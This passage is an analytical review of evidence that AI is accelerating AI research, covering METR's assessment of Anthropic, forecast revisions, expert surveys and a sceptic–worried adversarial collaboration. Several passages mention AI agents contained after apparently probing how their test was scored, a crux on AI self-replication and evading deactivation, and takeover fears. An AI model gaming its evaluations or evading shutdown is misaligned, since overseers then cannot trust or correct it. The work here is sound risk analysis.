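Even complete records would not show what happens when a company has far more researchers but no more chips, because no company has been in that position. A company could test this by giving some teams extra researchers, others extra computing power, and others both, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI systems in place of the extra researchers. They also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power,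 or twice as much of both. If most managers said that extra staff would be of little use without extra chips, a software-only explosion would look much less likely. The managers would be guessing, but they allocate staff and chips every week.

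## Is AI progress already speeding up? METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic gave four METR researchers access to some of the records that outsiders had lacked. They worked at the company for eleven weeks, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI was probably the main reason.

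Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR examined a claim in Anthropic's August risk report about how close the company was to this threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too highly for further improvement to show.

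### What METR saw

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces their list of the material they saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training computing and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with the two they believed knew most about measuring acceleration at the company. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason.

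METR had not expected to find much acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. A marked acceleration would therefore require some other input to grow remarkably fast. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, adds that most of the people on the project came to accept a doubling, although they still disagreed. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because its researchers had not expected it.

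### A line that gets steeper

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's public capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, it found that since around October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models changes this figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7, which excluded the newest models, in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule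 out that interpretation.

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a figure of about two. But the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies instead of with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with the other companies, or that it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than they had.

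Public data, including Epoch's index, are consistent with both views. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam agrees that Anthropic's released models have improved faster, but thinks much of this was catching up. Tadepalli, the economist who modelled efficiency and capability separately, expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he checked it against public data, but according to Rodriguez he ended up convinced by it.

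The figure of 1.9 is a measurement that depends on the choice of index. METR's broader conclusion, that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, is a judgement based on everything its staff saw. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index is misleading.

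The index may overstate the speed-up. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. But the index could also understate the change. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have barely accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

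### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, because 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of them can explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with Claude having contributed, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude learned to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that his colleagues were finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas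 at Claude and just see what sticks".

This is suggestive, but Anthropic is growing quickly and changing many things at once. Isolating AI's contribution would require knowing how fast the company would have progressed without it, and nobody ran that experiment. The 80% is therefore the least certain of METR's main figures, and the one that matters most to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

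The most dramatic numbers came from informal Slack polls of staff. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up the company.

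With λ at 0.6, the growth equation implies that twelve times as much research effort would make progress about 4.4 times as fast, whereas doubling the pace takes only about 3.2 times the effort. The mismatch means that the staff overestimate their gains, that their labour is a smaller part of the total effort than this comparison assumes, or both.

METR was already sceptical of such surveys in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk (METR, 2026). The sample was too small, and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it, as METR now believes it has.

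In METR's own survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had tentative reasons to doubt even these lower figures.

Other researchers tried to avoid self-reports. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output under every economic model he tried. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

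Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean. The AI tools would have to be as useful to Anthropic as a spell that let every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls such a gain very unlikely. METR's conclusion does not require a fourfold gain, because a gain of about threefold would be enough in the growth equation.

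### No sole inventor and no clear bottleneck

Staff said that AI helped mainly as an assistant, and METR did not find it making the most important contributions to model training on its own. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The study's support for forecasts of runaway progress is limited because people still directed the work that had doubled in pace, and nobody has yet observed what happens without their direction.

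METR also looked for limits in algorithms, training data, and the computing power available for training and experiments. It saw nothing likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it got more information. That METR found no bottleneck in eleven weeks is some evidence that no obvious one is close. It is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck that would appear only when progress was faster, such as a shortage of chips once AI was proposing ten times as many experiments.

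### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and indicate which findings depended on that material.

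ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for withholding details. He said that they were commercially sensitive, and that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

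The second reason is plausible, because a list of the methods that doubled one company's progress would be valuable to its competitors. But that is a better reason to withhold the methods than the measurements. Anthropic could probably reveal how much of its research computing goes to running AI agents, for example, without teaching competitors how to use them. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to appear both fast and responsible.

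Outsiders can check the scores of released models and the arithmetic that turns a set of scores into a rate of growth. They can also see how METR reasons about the evidence it was free to discuss. But they can't test the unreleased models or check the guess of 80% or the search for bottlenecks, so they have to trust METR on those.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) examines how far that trust is justified. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff owned shares in Anthropic. But it depends on companies for access, some of its staff have close friends who work at them, and one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. None of this suggests that the findings are wrong, but METR, unlike a bank examiner, can return only if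 the company allows it.

In a second review, METR used its access to compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was less than twofold, and Rodriguez reports that its private figure was 1.97, just under that limit.

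McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks and say where it stood relative to its threshold. Anthropic gave a partial answer on 10 November in the paperwork for the share sale. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, but had based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold.

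Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. The filing is somewhat credible because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But a forecast of future models is hard to prove false, and it gives outsiders no new data. Anthropic later announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

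### Other explanations for the steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores may show a single jump. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-time gain. After allowing for this, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the example where the index used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19, the large run would account for five points, and the new annual rate would be 14.

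Ord's reading is compatible with METR's finding that the computing power used for training did not grow faster. A company's total computing power can grow steadily even if the amount it uses for individual models rises in jumps. His figure is just below METR's confidence interval but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for believing in a doubling, only the main evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but it leaves everyone else unable to judge whether the doubling happened. The next few models should help, because if they keep gaining at the higher rate without another unusually large training run, a single jump will no longer explain the trend.

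Shifting computing power between stages of training could also produce a temporary acceleration. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If a company uses 2% of its computing power for training on reinforcement learning, it can increase that share 25-fold, to half the total, without buying more chips. After that, it can at most double that share.

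*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written before the report, predicts for this reason that the length of task AI can complete will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. The rapid growth the post describes began before the change at Anthropic, so they are separate events. But a finding about the growth of total computing power does not by itself rule out a shift of this kind. METR was able to test the idea because it had data on both stages of training, but readers of the public version can't.

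Higher spending is a broader possible explanation. Naam cites an analysis by Imas and Garicano, the economists who also doubted that an explosion was likely, which finds that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The analysis does not establish how much came from AI. The two explanations overlap, because money spent on running thousands of copies of Claude is both an input to research and a way of using AI to do it. To separate them, we would need to know whether better models would keep raising the pace if the budget stopped growing.

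The evidence hardest to reconcile with METR's interpretation comes from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, which in November published what Mother Jones calls richer data than METR's report contained. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, although many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI doubles the pace at one company and barely changes it at another, something else about Anthropic may explain the doubling, such as having been behind. Anthropic may also use AI better, but outsiders can't compare the two companies without similar records from both.

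Naam's newer figures from real work are also discouraging. AI completes tasks with 80% reliability when they are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict.

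These records are a good reason to doubt that each point on an index represents the same gain in practice. They do not directly contradict METR, which studied another company and found that AI helped mainly as an assistant. An assistant that can be trusted with only 15 minutes of work at a time may still speed up research considerably if a researcher can give it a hundred of those tasks a day. Naam calls it irresponsible of Anthropic not to publish similar data, which would do more to settle the matter than further argument about the line.

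### Forecasts after the report

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", revised its forecasts within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of their original scenario. Their forecasts are for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029, and he and the other contributors now also expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

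They reached this conclusion with several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic says AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
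| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the methods behind these dates rely on METR's estimate, figures from Anthropic, or both, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks. If Ord is right that progress is 1.4 times as fast, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

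The earliest date deserves particular caution. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress so much by November. To get February 2027, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which this happened. That is reasonable if METR's estimate is right and the model just had the wrong settings, but such a large surprise may also mean that the model is badly built or that the estimate is too high. The group looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations it had kept.

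Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, thinks trouble could come even sooner. Speaking for himself, he told an audience there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mowshowitz later reported that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. "A reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to respond.

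Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one or two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

Mowshowitz thought most of these changes were overdue. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. But he worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones found that even most people who fear such disasters think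 the disasters are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Small differences in the rate of progress can change the arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher by many months. Suppose one would take three more years to build at the old pace. At Ord's estimate of 1.4 times that pace, it would take about 26 months. At METR's 1.9, it would take 19 months, and at the top of the confidence interval, 13. The three years are a guess, and the dates would change if the pace kept rising or if progress ran into a bottleneck.

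## Why experts stay apart: surveys and a joint study by sceptics and the worried

Most of the people who brought their forecasts forward after METR's report were already worried about AI. Sceptics have been much harder to persuade, and for years the two camps disagreed even about what AI researchers as a group believed.

### Reading a date as an answer about danger

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. He based this on a one-question survey from that March, in which the AI society AAAI asked 193 of its fellows, all researchers with long records, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose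 never.

The question did not mention danger. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They say he drew a conclusion about danger from answers about dates by calling anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning one of the best-known people warning about AI saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell point out that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

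They relied on an older survey whose respondents did have to think about harm. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. The 29 who replied gave, on average, 60% to the two good outcomes combined, 19% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 8% to catastrophe.

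This question suits the purpose much better, but 29 people is a small sample, and the survey's headline figure depends on who else took part. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. The average was 35% or 36% in the two groups who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise, and about 20% in the other two. Dafoe was himself a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led.

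The two surveys hardly conflict on dates. The median top-cited researcher saw a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050, so it is unsurprising that most AAAI fellows put superintelligence beyond 2041. An expert could also believe both that superintelligence was far off and that it might end in disaster. Dafoe and Russell remark that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been a misreading, because the survey gave the fellows no way to say how sure they were. Someone who thought superintelligence 60% likely to happen in 2090 would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years".

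Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and nobody in the exchange disputed this.

### Newer surveys

Another survey, in 2016, asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average they saw a 50% chance of this by 2061, as Toby Ord notes in Nautilus. When AI Impacts asked researchers much the same question in 2023, they put the 50% date at 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 results, which come from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

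They also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. Researchers gave this a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later than their answer to the earlier question, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. This sensitivity to wording is a reason not to rely heavily on a single date. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

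The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts along with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from April and May 2026. The survey asked about AI that could outperform a top-10% professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expected the AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A reader of the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, doubted that experts are well enough calibrated for such dates to be very informative.

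On this question, the superforecasters expect powerful AI slightly sooner than the experts do. Yet in a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other. Some critics, including Scott Alexander, suspected that participants had spent too little time on the subject to understand it.

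### Eight weeks of discussion

The institute tested that suspicion with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the earlier tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested the first candidates, and the organisers looked for people likely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

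The study ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them later questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for the points their disagreement depended on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

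Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this very strictly, as either human extinction or at least a million years with a population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10% and the median worried participant at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

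Even this small convergence had little to do with argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to the risk after GPT-4 came out, not to anything a sceptic had said. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so we can't really say they moved towards the other side.

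Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the worried participants' summary of the sceptical case closely resembled what the sceptics had written, and vice versa. Some participants still complained that the others had misunderstood them.

### Scoring a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe. From these figures, Rosenberg and colleagues worked out how likely each person would consider a catastrophe if the answer was no. They could then calculate how much of the disagreement between two people would remain, on average, once both knew the answer.

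For example, suppose a worried person and a sceptic are asked whether testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The worried person puts the chance at 30%, and the sceptic puts it at 10%.

| | Worried person's estimate of catastrophe | Sceptic's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Testers find these abilities | 32% | 5.5% | 26.5 points |
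| Testers do not find them | 22% | 0.5% | 21.5 points |

Averaging their two forecasts gives a 20% chance of a yes, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 26.5 + 0.8 × 21.5, or 22.5 points. On average, the answer would remove 1.5 of the original 24 points, about 6%. A perfect crux would leave the two with the same estimate whichever way it came out. A question can score below zero if the answer is likely to push people further apart. The study's own scores use logarithms, because Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

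The real version of this question was among the best the participants found. For the median pair, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. In the invented case, all of the narrowing comes from a "no" answer, because the worried person becomes less worried as the years pass without bad news. The worried participants reasoned in the same way. The sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten after a "yes", but they saw only a 1% chance of that answer.

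Many questions scored badly for this last reason. If AI killed people in two separate disasters, the second larger than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030. Other questions scored badly because the answers wouldn't change people's estimates. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data page, a participant called Eve sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people, but would keep her estimate of catastrophe at 3% if it happened. The median member of each group also saw no value in learning whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, so quoting growth figures in arguments about the singularity may be a waste of time.

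Each group most wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds before 2030. If three of five named alignment researchers said that their estimates had halved, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not move. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason for these choices is that when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something surprising. That is sensible, but it only postpones the problem, because those people would first need other evidence to persuade them.

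The low scores are partly due to arithmetic. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, so almost any question will look weak to him in advance. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how far the groups would move if several surprising things happened together.

### What keeps them apart

The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. These are the medians for some of the other questions:

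| Question | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI replace people as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

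Both groups therefore expect very capable AI this century, and both see a serious chance that it eventually goes badly. The worried participants place that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years. This may be one reason the later joint statement in *Asterisk*, which dealt mainly with the next few years, contains so much agreement.

The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would commonly develop lethal goals, and they expected people to respond adequately to early signs of danger. They thought killing everyone would be very hard even for an advanced AI. That difficulty can't explain much of the gap, though, because the groups remained far apart when asked about 60% of humanity dying.

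These differences reflect different starting presumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they put the burden of proof on anyone who predicted a sudden end. The worried participants began from the extinction of many other large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. Hanson and Yudkowsky had earlier disagreed in a similar way about which parts of history were relevant.

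The groups also disagreed about how far to trust a theoretical argument. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic would not change theirs, because they found theoretical solutions no more persuasive than theoretical dangers. To be persuaded of the danger, they would need to see AI systems do something dangerous.

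Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future generally stem from beliefs about how technology changes over time, much more than from technical knowledge. The three beliefs they name concern whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path its development usually takes. The joint study supports them on the last two but offers little support on the first, since nearly everyone in both groups expected machines to outthink people by 2100.

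Part of the gap may come from asking for a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star *will* come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether one *could* come up, you might say 4/6. Two people with the same information can give very different numbers if one reports what the evidence supports and the other what it fails to rule out. The sceptics' demand for demonstrations seems closer to the first approach and the worried group's reasoning to the second, although Rosenberg and colleagues did not test this.

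One sceptic thought the numbers hardly mattered, writing that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high" and called for the same response. That is reasonable for minor precautions, which either figure would justify, but less convincing for something as drastic as halting AI research. The benefit of a halt would be 25 times as large at the higher risk, which could decide whether it is worth doing.

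### Which questions have answers yet

Most of the short-term questions are about whether something will happen by 2030, so until then only a yes can settle them. As of autumn 2026, the clearest candidate for a yes is the question of whether AI would solve new mathematical problems. METR reports that AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the answer is probably yes, depending on how strictly a judge applies the conditions. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the worried participants only 10%. A yes will do little to bring the two groups together, because neither expected it to change their views much.

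In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters were off by about ten years and the experts by about five. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters' dates less, but it is little evidence either way about whether capable AI would kill anyone.

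The question about self-copying AI remains open. The answer will be yes only if METR or a similar organisation concludes that leading models can plan how to replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face in July doesn't settle it, because it doesn't show that the agents could have avoided being switched off. The question's wording may also be unclear. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether an AI need only start new copies when someone deletes one, or whether it must break into secure computing clusters, which would normally take a team of engineers.

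Another question was whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power. The worried participants gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. OpenAI contained its agents in July and later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps fall short, though some might argue they come close, because withholding a model is not destroying it and METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. A yes would roughly double the median sceptic's estimate, to 0.2%.

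The worried group's favourite question, about the five alignment researchers, also stays open until 2030. One of the five, Paul Christiano, said in November that AI could take over within six to 12 months. He seems unlikely to report that his estimate has halved, but the answer could still be yes if three of the other four report that theirs have.

### Twenty-two people

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Most AI researchers' estimates probably fall between 0.1% and 25%, and people with less settled views might have changed them more. The organisers also wanted good communicators who would work with the other side. That should have made agreement easier, so the lack of it is more striking.

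The two groups also differed in profession. Nearly all the sceptics were general forecasters, while the worried participants mostly worked on AI or its risks. The gap might therefore reflect professional habits as much as opinions about AI. People who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and good forecasters learn to treat dramatic change as unlikely. A study with more worried superforecasters and sceptical AI researchers could separate the effect of profession from that of opinion.

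With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest estimate, so one or two people can shift it. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rankings among the cruxes could be due to chance, although several of the worried group's top questions held up when they tested for this. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news about GPT-4 for eight weeks without talking to the other side, so, as with the vote at the Munk Debate, we can't tell how much of the small shift came from the arguments.

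Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since published the study in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Those limits also appear outside AI. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The scholars in those projects could run experiments to test their disagreements, whereas the 22 forecasters were arguing about an event that most of them will not live to see confirmed or ruled out.

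## What the exchanges have in common, and what opposed texts do to readers

In the 2023 joint study, the sceptics and the worried participants came to understand each other's reasons, but their estimates hardly changed. Most public exchanges about the singularity break down long before the two sides reach that understanding, as the five checks from the discussion of Danaylov's lists show.

| Exchange | Same claim | Same time span | Stated mechanism | Answer to the best point | Deciding observation | Verdict |
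|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, and Brown and Duguid (2000–01) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Good on society, out of date on machines |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008–26) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Found the right questions late |
| Chalmers and Thorstad (2010–24) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Clear premises, little evidence for the main one |
| Anissimov and Munkittrick (2011) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Too late | A real dispute that stopped early |
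| Kurzweil, and Allen and Greaves (2011) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Too late | Partly about different texts |
| Danaylov's two lists (2012) | Rarely | No | Rarely | No | No | Two sets of predictions |
| Etzioni, and Dafoe and Russell (2016) | Partly | No | Not needed | Yes | Yes | A better survey question could settle it |
| Chollet and Yudkowsky (2017) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Thorough, but leaves speed open |
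| LeCun and Russell (2019) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Located the disagreement, then stopped |
| Munk Debate (2023) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | The two sceptics disagreed with each other |
| Joint study of sceptics and the worried (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weak | Mutual understanding, little movement |
| "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | One is about a laboratory, the other about society |
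| Joint statement by both groups (November 2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Promised | Clear disagreements, vague predictions |
| Naam and the growth models (2026) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Companies hold the data |
| METR and its critics (2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Easiest to settle, hardest to check |

Authors mostly answered the other side's best point when they were replying to a particular text or person. Danaylov wrote both of his lists himself, with no opponent to object. The two texts of April 2025 appeared almost together, so neither could properly answer the other. The same people answered each other much better once they had to agree on every sentence of a joint statement.

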